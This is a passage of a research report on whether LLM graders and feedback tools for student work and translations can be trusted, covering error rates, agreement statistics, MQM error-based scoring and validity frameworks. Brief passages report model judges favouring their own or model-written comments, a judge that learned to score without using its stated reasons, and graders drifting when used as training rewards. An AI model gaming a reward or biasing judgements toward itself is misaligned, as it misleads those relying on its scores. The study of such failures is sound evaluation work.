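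However, preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. In a study reviewed by Chen and colleagues, Balse and colleagues (2023) had teaching assistants rank explanations of the errors in 30 student programs. GPT-3.5's explanations ranked about as high as the best human's (average ranks 2.48 and 2.45), but two instructors found an incorrect statement in half of the model's explanations.

### Errors in the feedback itself

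The error rate is lower when the model is better and has the correct solution. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam on a platform that sent GPT-4 their answers, the correct solutions and the scoring guidelines. The researchers read all 2,389 of GPT-4's comments and found at least one error in 167 of them, or 6.99%. They counted anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student, so some of the errors were small.

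GPT-4 made most of its errors on wrong answers. About 11% of its comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of those on right answers, so the students who most needed feedback got the least accurate comments. Each student received about 34 comments, of which an average of 2.4 contained an error.

Students could easily notice some of the errors. GPT-4 told ten students that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the answer was 30 cents, and in one comment it invented birds and fish for a question about dogs and cats. A harder error to spot appeared in 30 comments on a regression question, where GPT-4 treated a variable that recorded only whether a household had children as the number of children. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about fluent but wrong explanations like this, which can leave a student misunderstanding a concept. Students could hardly be relied on to report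 such errors, since 93% rated the comments as rather or very useful in a survey at the end of the course.

Two of the 38 questions produced 64 of the 167 faulty comments, and 13 produced none. An instructor who tested each question with a few typical wrong answers beforehand could probably have caught the worst cases.

In the neurology pilot, a consultant found no medical inaccuracies in the model's 40 comments. This rate is lower than 6.99%, but a true error rate of about 7% would still produce no inaccuracies in a sample of 40 about one time in 18.

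### Using a model to rate the feedback

Rating feedback by hand is slow, so researchers often ask another language model to do it. They usually validate this model's ratings by measuring how well they agree with human ratings. This raises the same problem as using agreement to validate a model that grades student essays.

In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three researchers label 200 comments on computer science assignments using 16 criteria. The researchers scored six criteria about content, such as specificity and clarity, from 0 to 2. The other ten were yes-or-no questions about the kind of guidance given and any false statements. Four OpenAI models then rated comments on the same criteria.

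| | All criteria: accuracy | All criteria: kappa | Content criteria: accuracy | Content criteria: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 73–75% | 0.59–0.62 | 59–66% | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 after training on 100 labelled comments | 80% | 0.69 | 74% | 0.32 |
| Human coders | 77–80% | 0.61–0.72 | 63–68% | 0.44–0.51 |

Over all 16 criteria combined, the prompted models look nearly as reliable as the human coders, but on the content criteria their agreement with people was barely better than chance. The overall kappa is probably high because the criteria have different typical answers. A rater who knows only that comments are usually clear and rarely contradict themselves will agree with people on most labels without distinguishing good comments from bad ones.

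Accuracy on the content criteria is misleading too. The researchers trained a second version of GPT-4.1 on 45 comments whose labels came with written explanations. Its accuracy on content was 67.5%, higher than that of any prompted model, but its kappa was 0 and its average F1 over the three possible ratings was 0.269. A rater that always gives the same rating would get these figures. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.675/(1 + 0.675), or 0.806, for that rating and 0 for the other two, an average of 0.269.

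The training on 100 labels without explanations helped considerably, so the main weakness seems to be relying on prompting alone. Chu and colleagues found the same for essays. They had educational experts choose the better of two comments, so guessing would match the experts half the time. With its best prompt, GPT-5.1 matched the experts in 75% of cases on specificity, 68% on validity and 62% on helpfulness. A model of about three billion parameters, trained for the task, matched them in 86% of cases on helpfulness.

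Model raters also favour text written by models. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used five copies of a model to grade one aspect of writing each, and a sixth to combine their scores and comments. On 48 GRE practice essays, this raised the quadratic weighted kappa with the official scores for all four open models tested, including from 0.68 to 0.81 for Gemma 3 12B.

The feedback did not improve as uniformly, even according to the study's own judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which compared the models' comments with the official commentaries. Gemma 3 27B's agreement on scores rose, but the judge rated its comments more relevant to the essay in 65% of comparisons, down from 77%. Models with similar agreement on scores also differed in how helpful their feedback was. Without the division of labour, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same kappa (0.68 and 0.69), but the judge rated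 Gemma's feedback more helpful than the official commentary in 92% of cases and Llama's in only 42%.

To check the judge, two of the researchers compared 12 pairs of comments themselves, and a third settled their differences. The two agreed well on which comment was more specific and actionable (kappa 0.80), but the judge's kappa with the settled choice was 0. The judge had chosen the comments from this version of Gemma every time in the full comparison. Because its choice was constant, the kappa of 0 shows that it did not discriminate, but does not show how often it was wrong. The official commentaries were also at a disadvantage because they were written to explain a score, not to help a student revise.

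In the study by Chen and colleagues, the o1 model was biased towards its own comments, rating them higher than the human raters did and rating the teaching assistants' comments lower. Its agreement with the human raters was weakest on whether a comment identified a problem in the student's answer, with kappas of 0.14 to 0.28. That criterion is the closest to error detection, so a developer who relied on such ratings would learn little about whether the feedback names the right errors.

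*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya et al., 2025) describes a competition in which more than 50 teams tried to build better automatic raters, based on the MRBench dimensions. Their systems had to predict whether people had rated each of 1,547 tutor replies "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The organisers ranked the systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which stops a system from doing well by always predicting the most common label. Always answering "yes" gave 74% accuracy on whether the tutor had identified the mistake, but a macro F1 of only 0.28.

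The best macro F1 was 0.72 for judging whether a reply identified the mistake, 0.60 for whether it pointed to the mistake's location and 0.58 for whether it gave guidance. Much of the difficulty came from the middle label, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best results rose to 0.92 for identification and 0.84 for location. Automatic raters can therefore pick out replies that miss the mistake altogether, but are less reliable at separating a clear hint from a muddled one.

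### Whether the work improves

A more direct test is to have someone follow the feedback and see whether the work improves. This would show that the advice to heat more water doesn't help, which a careless rater might miss.

Chu and colleagues used small language models as stand-ins for students. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments on each aspect of each essay, and trained raters picked the best and the worst. Two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters then revised the essays using either the best or the worst comments. Scores from an automatic essay scorer rose more when the models used the best comments. Experts also compared 300 pairs of essays revised by one of the models and preferred the version based on the best comments 70% of the time. When GPT-5.1 picked the best and worst comments instead, the ones it picked as best did not consistently lead to larger gains.

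The experts' preference is stronger evidence than the automatic scores, because the scorer may reward proxies such as length. But unlike a human student, a small language model has no earlier misunderstanding to overcome, does not get discouraged, and may follow instructions that a 14-year-old would ignore.

Trials with real students avoid this problem. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. One group received ordinary feedback from teaching assistants. For the other group, the assistants saw suggestions from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or dismiss. This second group wrote significantly better revisions. The gains were larger where assistants adopted more suggestions, but adoption was not randomised, and assistants may have adopted more when a draft had obvious gaps. The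 trial supports giving such a tool to human graders, but it did not test sending the model's comments straight to students.

A better revision also does not show that the student has learned anything. Suppose 100 students get an answer wrong. If the comment reveals the right answer, 95 of them correct it, but only 30 can solve a similar problem a week later. If the comment gives a hint, 60 correct their answer and 45 solve the later problem. Researchers who measured only revisions would conclude that revealing the answer works better, even though more students could solve the later problem after getting a hint.

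One precaution is to exclude feedback that gives the answer away, as *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) does when analyzing which elements of feedback lead learners to correct a wrong answer. The paper also treats an immediate correction as a sign of short-term support, not of lasting learning. Even when the feedback doesn't contain the answer, a learner who knows that the first attempt was wrong can sometimes succeed by trying something else.

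### Whether students learn

The better test is a new task without help. Chen and colleagues review four randomised trials that included one, by Meyer, by Kinder and by Zhou, each with colleagues, and by Pankiewicz and Baker:

| Trial | Students | Compared with | While feedback was available | On later work without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer (2024) | 459 pupils writing in English as a foreign language | No feedback | Better revisions (0.19 standard deviations) | No significant difference on a new essay (0.13) |
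| Kinder (2025) | 269 trainee teachers | One expert-written text for everyone | Not compared | Slightly better justifications, but no more correct decisions |
| Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) | 248 programming students | Standard error messages and test results | Less confusion and frustration, by students' own account | Faster work (27 minutes instead of 33), but no better scores |
| Zhou (2025) | 257 programming students | Standard error messages | Slightly higher scores and fewer students stuck | Almost no benefit left |

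The clearest warning comes from the trial by Zhou and colleagues, in which students had feedback from GPT-4 in the first half of each module but not in the second. They did somewhat better than the control group while they had the feedback, and about as well as the control group afterwards. The feedback apparently helped them finish the exercises but didn't make them better at later ones.

In Meyer and colleagues' trial, the effect on the new essay was not significant, but its p-value of 0.259 implies a confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.36, so the benefit may have vanished or may have been as large as it was for the revisions. An automatic scorer graded the essays, so the result also depends on score agreement (a kappa of 0.76 with experts), which has the limits discussed in this report.

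Kinder and colleagues compared the model's feedback with expert-written text that already contained the correct decision and several ways to justify it, which is a harder test than a comparison with no feedback. The small advantage on a new case is therefore evidence in favour of the model's feedback. Pankiewicz and Baker's students also seem to have retained some benefit, since they worked faster after the feedback had ended.

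Feedback can only help students who read it. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) examines lessons in which learners could request feedback from a language model. The offer did not significantly raise scores on a later test. Among learners who had the offer, those more likely to request feedback had higher predicted scores, while among learners without the offer this relationship was nearly absent. But the difference between the two relationships was not significant either (0.04, confidence interval −0.04 to 0.12), so the title overstates the overall result. A rater who sees only the comment can't predict whether a student will ask for it, and a grader with excellent ratings may have no effect on a class that doesn't open its comments.

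## Computing the score from the listed errors

Some graders name errors that their scores do not reflect, and others give accurate scores without naming the errors. An obvious remedy is to have the grader only list the errors and have a program compute the score from the list with fixed deductions. Every listed error then affects the score. Machine translation is a good test of this approach because human experts were already scoring translations this way.

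### How a list of errors becomes a score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework from 2014 for assessing translations. An annotator compares a translation with its source, marks the span of each error, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, sets out the weights that WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, adopted. A major error costs 5 points, a minor error 1 and a punctuation error 0.1, and the total deduction stops at 25:

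$$\text{score} = -\min\Bigl(25,\ \sum_j w_j\Bigr)$$

Here $w_j$ is the deduction for error $j$. Suppose a German medicine leaflet means "Do not chew the tablets. Take one tablet twice a day with a glass of water." A program translates it as:

> Chew the tablets. Take one tablet twice a day with a glass from water

| Error | Category | Severity | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not" is missing | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
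| "from" instead of "of" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
| No full stop at the end | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The score is −6.1. Many different lists of errors lead to the same score. A grader that overlooked the missing "do not" but wrongly marked "twice a day" as a major error would also give −6.1.

The weights are a convention. For its latest competition, WMT (2026) converts lists into scores by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, which gives the leaflet 85. Five minor errors lowered the score as much as one major error under the older weights but lower it more under the new ones, so a translation with five minor errors now ranks below one with a single major error, even though the lists are unchanged. Anyone who prefers other weights can recompute the scores without regrading anything.

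### A language model as the annotator

GEMBA-MQM replaces the annotator with a language model. The model receives the source, the translation and three worked examples, then lists the errors with their categories and severities. The usual weights convert this list into a score.

Kim tested how accurately GPT-4o applied the labels in this role. Kim marked the errors in advance, so the model only had to assign each one a category and a severity. On 1,000 passages translated from Chinese into English, with ten error categories in equal numbers, it assigned the right category 28% of the time and the right severity 53% of the time. It labelled 64% of the errors as major and 43% as mistranslations, although only 10% were mistranslations.

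In another set of 1,000 translations, half had no errors, and GPT-4o did not recognise any of these as error-free. Kim suspects this was because the prompt did not offer "no error" as a severity. The test may also have encouraged the model to report errors, since it presented a marked passage and asked for a label. Still, a grader that did this would deduct points from error-free work.

Kim's replacement, RUBRIC-MQM, has the model rate each error on a scale up to 100 with described levels, instead of choosing between major and minor. On high-quality human translations, this raised the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's overall scores from 0.11 to 0.35. But on the set with ten equal categories, the share of correct categories fell from 28% to 26%, and the model still recognised only 12% of the error-free translations.

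Even MQM scores computed from human annotations had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's overall scores for those high-quality translations. Good translations have few errors, so their computed scores are all close to zero, though a reader may still prefer one translation to another.

### Scores, error spans and corrections at WMT 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with separate tasks for predicting a translation's quality score, marking its error spans, and correcting it. The first two tasks covered 16 language pairs. For 14 of these, annotators marked the errors and then chose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. For the other two, the score was calculated from the marked errors using the MQM formula.

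The organisers assessed predicted scores in two ways. They checked how well an entry agreed with people on which of two translation systems was better, and how often it agreed on which of two translations of the same passage was better. For error spans they calculated F1 character by character, with half credit for the wrong severity. A dash in the table means that the entry did not take part in that task:

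| Entry | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of a passage | Error spans (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | – |
| TASER-Ref (built on o3) | 0.846 | 0.549 | – |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | – |
| Google (MetricX-25 for scores, GemSpanEval for spans) | 0.711 | 0.530 | 13.5% |
| AutoLQA | 0.707 | 0.398 | 9.1% |
| AIP (built on o3 and o4-mini) | – | – | 11.6% |

GPT-4.1, with a simple prompt, was the best at comparing systems. YiSi-1, an older kind of program that measures how close a translation is in meaning to a human one, was the best at scoring single passages. On single passages, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a program that saw only the translation, not the source (0.494), which the organisers included to expose misleading cues.

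GemSpanEval was the best at marking errors. On the 14 language pairs with a second human annotator, its F1 averaged 13.0%, compared with 47.5% for that annotator. The second annotator's F1 ranged from 12% for translations into Japanese and Chinese to 93% for those into Maasai, where whole passages were often wrong, so annotators could easily agree on where the errors were. For Japanese, AIP's F1 was 10%, nearly as good as the second annotator's 12%.

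The correction task used another automatic metric, COMET, to measure whether the translations improved. The best entry, which had language models retranslate the text, gained 0.020 points on a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect score. The runner-up gained 0.003, and the other four entries lowered the score. The last-place entry had blanked out the errors that a machine had listed and asked a model to fill the gaps.

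Few teams entered more than one task, so the rankings overlap too little for a general comparison. Among the teams that did, success in one task did not reliably carry over to another. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that Google trained for scores and for spans, both from its open model Gemma 3. The span model came first, but the scoring model finished well behind the leaders. Phrase, the company behind AutoLQA, entered all three tasks. AutoLQA had the lowest F1 of the three main entries on spans, but Phrase's best correction system, which did not use the supplied error lists, came second in the correction task.

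Even the ranking on spans depends on the averaging method. If every passage counts equally, regardless of how many errors it contains, AIP leads with 30.3% and GemSpanEval falls behind AutoLQA.

TASER-Ref, a grader built on o3, agreed closely with people on which translation systems were better. AIP, an error finder built on o3 and o4-mini, marked few of the characters that people had marked as errors. This suggests that much the same model can be good at ranking systems and poor at finding errors, but it doesn't establish it, because the two had different prompts and only TASER-Ref used human reference translations.

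### Good scores from poor lists, and the reverse

The F1 figures from 2025 are probably too low, because the human error lists used to compute them were incomplete. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark the errors in 600 translations from English into Russian. With two of their lists as the reference, the third linguist's list contained 47% of the errors, while the lists by WMT's annotators contained only 12%. A grader that found the errors professionals see would often have been marked wrong against WMT's lists, at least in Russian.

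Popov and colleagues also computed MQM scores from the lists, which tests the remedy directly. The 600 translations formed 300 pairs, each containing two translations of the same source, and they checked how often a grader's computed scores favoured the same translation as the experts' scores did. They matched spans by the loose rule, so the F1 values are not comparable with those from WMT.

| Grader | F1 of the list | Pairs ranked correctly by the computed score |
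|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shown both translations together | 40.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 31.3% | 58.7% |

With a short prompt and two carefully chosen examples, several models matched the experts' lists at least as well as another expert did. A combination of three models reached 52.1% and found 82% of the serious errors, while the third expert found 65%. The combination cost about one twenty-eighth as much as the expert.

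But a better error list did not always produce a better score. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced lists with nearly the same F1, yet the ranking accuracy of their computed scores differed by almost 14 percentage points, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 300 pairs. When given both translations at once, Gemini 3 Flash produced a worse list, but its ranking accuracy rose by five points, though that gain could be partly chance. In a test with GPT-5.2, replacing the GEMBA-MQM instructions with the researchers' own raised F1 from 34.7% to 45.7%, while ranking accuracy stayed at 64% to 65%.

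This can happen because the computed score depends on the number and severity of the listed errors, not on where they are. A list with the right number of major errors in the wrong places gives exactly the right score. F1 counts a missing comma and a reversed instruction equally, so a grader can find nearly every error and still rank the translations badly because it misjudges severity. Popov and colleagues found that judging severity is a separate skill from finding errors, and that both experts and models tend to underrate major errors.

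A score that matches the grader's own list of errors is also weak evidence that the list is correct. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a model trained to produce both a score and error spans, and its predicted scores correlated strongly with the scores computed from its spans. But at WMT in 2025, the larger version had an F1 of only 12.6% for detecting error spans.

### Whether the score or the reasons come first

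Many graders still choose the score themselves, and then the order of the output matters. A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the ones before it. If the score comes first, a reason written afterwards cannot have influenced it, but the score can influence the reason. The model may end up defending a number it has already committed to. (Many current models reason at length before answering, so the visible order is a weaker guide than it was. A score at the top may follow from reasoning that the user never sees.)

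*Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts on a standard public set of school essays. Some prompts asked only for a score or only for feedback, and others asked for both, with the score first or last. One reason for putting the explanation first was an earlier observation that models justify wrong scores after giving them. Asking for both made the scores more accurate but had little effect on how helpful human and model raters found the feedback. The models tested are long out of date, and helpfulness ratings can't show whether the feedback named the right faults.

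Newer results are mixed. Writing fixed notes first helped the judge in the study by Tapwal and colleagues, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored weak olympiad proofs far too high even though it analysed them in the same response. Training can't be relied on to make the score depend on the reasons either, since the judge that Wang and colleagues rewarded only for its reasons learned to score without using them.

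When the model lists its reasons first, the score can depend on them, and computing the score from the list ensures that it does. But the model still assigns the severities. If it has already formed an overall impression of an essay, it could label a slip "major" to bring the total down to match that impression, and the list would again only justify the score.

### Marks and explanations tested separately

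If the score is not computed from a list of errors, researchers need another way to find out what it was based on. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried one on scanned undergraduate exam answers and tested the marks separately.

Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model that reads images, agreed with the examiner more closely than two other lecturers did. After training on 1,483 of the examiner's marks, it marked 291 further criteria. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the examiner was 0.727, and its marks differed from the examiner's by 0.435 on average. The two lecturers marked the same criteria. Their kappas with the examiner were 0.564 and 0.497, and their kappa with each other was 0.592.

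The model had an advantage over the lecturers because it had been trained on this examiner's marking. But even without that training it reached 0.599, about as close to the examiner as a colleague would be. Its marks were less consistent than these figures suggest. When the researchers ran the trained model five times with some randomness in its output, its marks differed between runs on 58% of the criteria.

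The model gave each mark as a score followed by a written justification. Tonmoy and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, an attention map, which highlights the parts of the page the model weighted most heavily in producing the mark. If the map is accurate, covering those parts should change the mark more than covering an equal area chosen at random.

On 30 criteria, covering the highlighted parts of the page did not reliably change the mark more than covering random parts. With 10% of the page covered, the mark moved by an average of 0.37 for highlighted parts and 0.28 for random ones. With half the page covered, random covering had the larger effect (0.82 compared with 0.62). None of the differences was statistically significant, and at every setting, covering the highlighted parts had the larger effect in at most seven of the 30 cases. A sample of 30 could easily miss a modest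 effect, and another way of drawing the maps might work better.

Four lecturers then rated the explanations for ten answers on clarity, usefulness and similar criteria. One lecturer's ratings averaged about 1.7 out of 5 and another's about 4.3, and the four did not agree on which explanations were better.

### What an auditor can check

When a program computes the score from the listed errors, no attention map is needed to explain it, because each deduction belongs to an entry on the list. Anyone can delete an entry and see how the score changes. On the computer-vision exam, some models described the partial credit a student had earned and then gave a zero, which a program adding up the credit would have prevented. Students can also dispute a specific entry, arguing that it is not an error or that it is minor, without guessing how the grader arrived at the score.

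Any weakness in the list carries over to the score, including a length that depends on the prompt. Separate prompts for each criterion nearly tripled the number of problems that GPT-4o named in the graduate students' literature reviews. If a program had computed the scores, the deductions would have nearly tripled too. When Popov and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to look again and add any errors it had missed, its lists grew by about 30%, judging by the change in precision and recall. The ranking of translations barely worsened, because all of them lost points, but a fixed pass mark would be too high after such a change of prompt.

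Fixed weights also suit some kinds of work better than others. Most translation errors are local, so a fixed deduction per error is reasonable. In one of the high-school exam answers, a wrong trigonometric identity lost most of the points because the later steps depended on it. The same mistake in the last line might have lost a single point. A formula for mathematics would need to account for which steps depend on which, and a person or a model would have to judge that.

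Another limit of checking the list is that it catches false alarms but not omissions, because an auditor reads only the entries that are there. The grader that overlooked the missing "do not" in the medicine leaflet also wrongly objected to "twice a day", so its score of −6.1 was correct by accident. If a careful reviewer strikes out the false objection, the score rises to −1.1. Every remaining entry is then true, and the leaflet looks nearly perfect even though it tells patients to chew the tablets. To find the missing "do not", the reviewer has to compare the translation with the German original.

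## What a score alone can be used for

A company choosing between two translation programs can use a grader's scores alone, as long as the better program gets the higher average score over a few hundred texts. It doesn't need to know what is wrong with any one text. A hospital that plans to print a translated medicine leaflet does need to know if the leaflet wrongly tells patients to chew the tablets, so relying on the same grader could be dangerous there.

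### Validity depends on the use

Testing specialists define validity for a particular use of a score. According to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying which use is meant. By the same reasoning, nobody can validate an LLM grader in general, only for a particular use.

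The *Standards* also call for evidence of how scorers work whenever the argument for a score depends on how they work. A company that claims only to predict teachers' scores can rely mainly on agreement statistics. If it also claims that its grader finds the errors a teacher would find, it needs evidence of error detection too. Anyone who reports several marks should show that they are distinct, which would be hard for the sub-scores in Zhao and colleagues' study because some correlations between them reached 0.99. A school that uses a score for something its developer never validated has to justify that use itself.

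The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure with two steps: state every claim that a use of the scores relies on, then evaluate each claim. For an essay exam, the claims usually form a chain:

1. Scoring: the mark is the one a competent marker would give.
2. Generalisation: the student would get a similar mark on another set of questions.
3. Extrapolation: the mark reflects how well the student writes outside the exam.
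4. Decision: students above the pass mark are ready for the next course.

Agreement with human scores is evidence for the first claim but provides little evidence for the other three. A diagnosis depends on a different chain of claims, none of which is about scores: the answer contains the error the grader names, the student made that error because of a misconception rather than a slip, and teaching the point again will help.

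Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a use of it is justified. An LLM grader shows why someone might want to separate them, since its score may be what the developer says it is, a prediction of the teacher's score, and still not help a student decide what to revise.

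Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS, the company behind e-rater, applied this thinking to machine scoring in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). They asked for five kinds of evidence, only one of which is agreement with human scores. The other four are whether the scoring method suits the test's purpose, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores generalize across tasks and versions of the test, and how they affect test takers, including subgroups.

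Many testing programmes remember the framework mostly for its numbers. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the three thresholds in common use:

- The quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human should be at least 0.70. (A correlation of that size means that the machine's scores account for about half of the variation in the human ones.)
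- It should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The difference between the average scores should be less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The hypothetical grader that deducted three points from every short answer had a QWK of 0.80 and no bias. It found neither of the errors in the class, but it would still pass all three tests if the QWK between two teachers were below 0.90.

Casabianca and colleagues examine another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which allows for noise in the human ratings. If $M$ is the machine's score and $T$ is the average score that many human raters would give the same response, then

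$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(M-T)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

A grader that gives every response the average score has a PRMSE of 0, and one that predicts $T$ perfectly has a PRMSE of 1. On one reported test item, a grader had a QWK of 0.86 and an average score almost equal to the human average, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. So a grader can pass the usual thresholds and still do poorly on a different measure of accuracy. But $T$ is itself a score, so a grader that predicted $T$ perfectly for the wrong reasons would still have a PRMSE of 1.

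### Six uses and the evidence for each

| Use | What the user relies on | Evidence needed | Is agreement on scores enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a cohort | Better work gets a higher score | Agreement on single pieces of work from similar students, also within subgroups | Nearly |
| Certifying a person | People above the pass mark meet the standard | Accuracy near the pass mark, a link with independent measures, a workable appeal | No, but it is a large part |
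| Diagnosing a misconception | The student holds the misconception that the grader names | Recall and precision against an annotated error list, follow-up questions | No |
| Advising a revision | Following the advice helps | Accurate comments, ratings on a feedback rubric, later work without help | No |
| Comparing models | The grader's mistakes favour neither model | Agreement on averages, tests for bias towards length or a model family | Usually, if the bias is small |
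| Supplying a training reward | The score stays accurate as the model adapts to it | New human ratings of the trained model's output | No |

A harsh or lenient grader can still rank a cohort if it is equally harsh or lenient with everyone. Its developer has to measure its agreement with human scores on work like the cohort's, because agreement at one university is a poor guide to agreement at another. Subgroups matter because a grader can rank students well within each group and still place one whole group too high, as e-rater apparently did with GRE essays from mainland China.

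Certifying someone depends on accuracy near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and a grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. A student whose work deserves 60 fails about 2% of the time, but one whose work deserves 53 fails 27% of the time. An agreement statistic covers all students, so when few are near the pass mark, it makes the grader look more reliable than it is for those few.

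University degrees have several such boundaries. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the announcement of the study of psychology assignments from three British universities, reports that AI matched the human degree class on around half of the essays. That is low for a decision that can affect a graduate's job applications, even though two human markers would not always choose the same class either.

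How much recall a diagnosis needs depends on who it is for. Say 15 pupils in a class of 30 believe that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, and a grader detects this in 60% of them with hardly any false alarms. The teacher sees about nine names, which is enough reason to reteach the topic to the whole class. But with the same grader, a pupil who holds this belief and works alone at home has a 40% chance of not being told about the mistake.

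Using a grader to advise students on revisions requires the most evidence, because a comment can be true but useless, and a student can improve a draft without learning anything. Using it to compare two models requires much less. A developer can have people judge a few hundred pairs of the two models' answers and check that the grader's mistakes don't favor either model.

A score used as a training reward needs to be rechecked during training, because training shifts the model's writing toward whatever the grader scores highly. Schools have a similar problem, which teachers call washback. If an exam rewards long-winded essays, teachers will eventually teach pupils to write them.

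### Ranking without listing errors

The case for using scores alone is at its best in comparative judgement, a method that ranks work without anyone naming an error. A judge looks at two pieces of writing and chooses the better one. After many such choices, a statistical model gives each piece a position on a scale, so that the probability of piece A beating piece B is

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

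where $a$ and $b$ are their positions. A piece that is one unit ahead should win 73% of the time. Nothing in the model refers to spelling, argument or anything else about the writing.

No More Marking sells assessments of this kind to schools and has used AI judges for about a year. *The black box of AI assessment*, by its director of education and its chief executive, Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that a person and an AI judge do so 82% to 83% of the time. Besides agreement, it reports that children's writing improves quickly at first and then more slowly in the AI judges' results, as earlier research would predict. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well in both groups.

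Christodoulou and Wheadon say that many of the largest disagreements arose because a person had pressed the wrong button or been put off by bad handwriting. Christodoulou has also suggested that human markers are black boxes too. That is fair, since exam candidates have long accepted grades from markers whose reasoning they never see.

This is a good argument for ranking, though the evidence comes from the seller and has some gaps. Older children write more, so a judge that only counted words might produce a similar growth curve, and a pupil who writes a lot in one session probably writes a lot in the next.

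The AI judges agree with one another more often than people do, but they agree with people slightly less often than two people agree with each other. If the AI judges shared people's preferences and were only more consistent, they should agree with people more often than that. For example, if all pairs were equally hard, 85% agreement between two people would mean that each person makes the majority's choice about 92% of the time, so a judge who always made that choice would agree with a person about 92% of the time. Provided that the figures come from similar pairs, the AI judges must share some preferences that people don't have, and using more AI judges won't remove those preferences.

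As a safeguard, the company has people make 10% of the judgements, so that a person sees every piece twice. This should expose a ranking that drifts away from human preferences, but it can't expose an error that the AI judges overlooked, because the person also records only a choice. Christodoulou has looked for ways to trick the judges into giving an undeserved top mark and hasn't found one, but the company still plans to study systematic attacks, unusual responses, comparisons with outside tests, and washback.

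Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School in London, is more cautious in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*. Copeland accepts that marking is a burden. An instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each handles 85,000 words in total. But Copeland warns that when AI drafts the feedback and the instructor barely engages with it, students lose the instructor's expertise, one of the main things they came for. Copeland also cites research in which students distrust AI grading and find its feedback impersonal.

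Distrust doesn't show that a score is wrong, and the loss of expertise concerns comments far more than scores. An instructor can therefore still use scores to rank essays without meaning to teach through them, but both points count against using the ranking in place of reading. An instructor who hasn't read the essays can't learn from a ranking what the class misunderstood.

### What a human check can catch

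Schools and exam boards often propose having a person check the grader's work, but the mistakes that person can catch depend on what they look at.

In the class of 200 described earlier, the grader deducted points for short answers. A teacher who marks 20 randomly chosen answers and compares only the totals should expect to agree with the grader on 18 of them, and might reasonably approve it. If the teacher also read the grader's comments alongside the answers, they would see that every deduction was for length and none was for the errors that half the class had made.

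A teacher who starts from the grader's list of errors can find false alarms but not omissions. To estimate recall, the teacher has to write a separate list before seeing the grader's. Otherwise, the teacher may accept a plausible list and stop looking for other errors.

The sample must include scripts that lost no marks. Suppose a grader finds each error with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. It will miss every error in fewer than 1% of the scripts that contain three errors, but in 20% of the scripts that contain only one. Those scripts will lose no marks, so a check limited to scripts with deductions would leave them out.

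The same goes for checks that send only uncertain cases to people. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, the trade body for digital assessment, describes a project whose marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses. Responses with low confidence went to human reviewers, and the project kept records so that anyone could scrutinise its decisions. This is a sensible use of examiners' time, but a grader that overlooks an error has no particular reason to report low confidence, so some of the confident cases belong in the sample too. The association doesn't say what counted as agreement, or whether the 91% includes the responses that people marked.

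### How many errors to check

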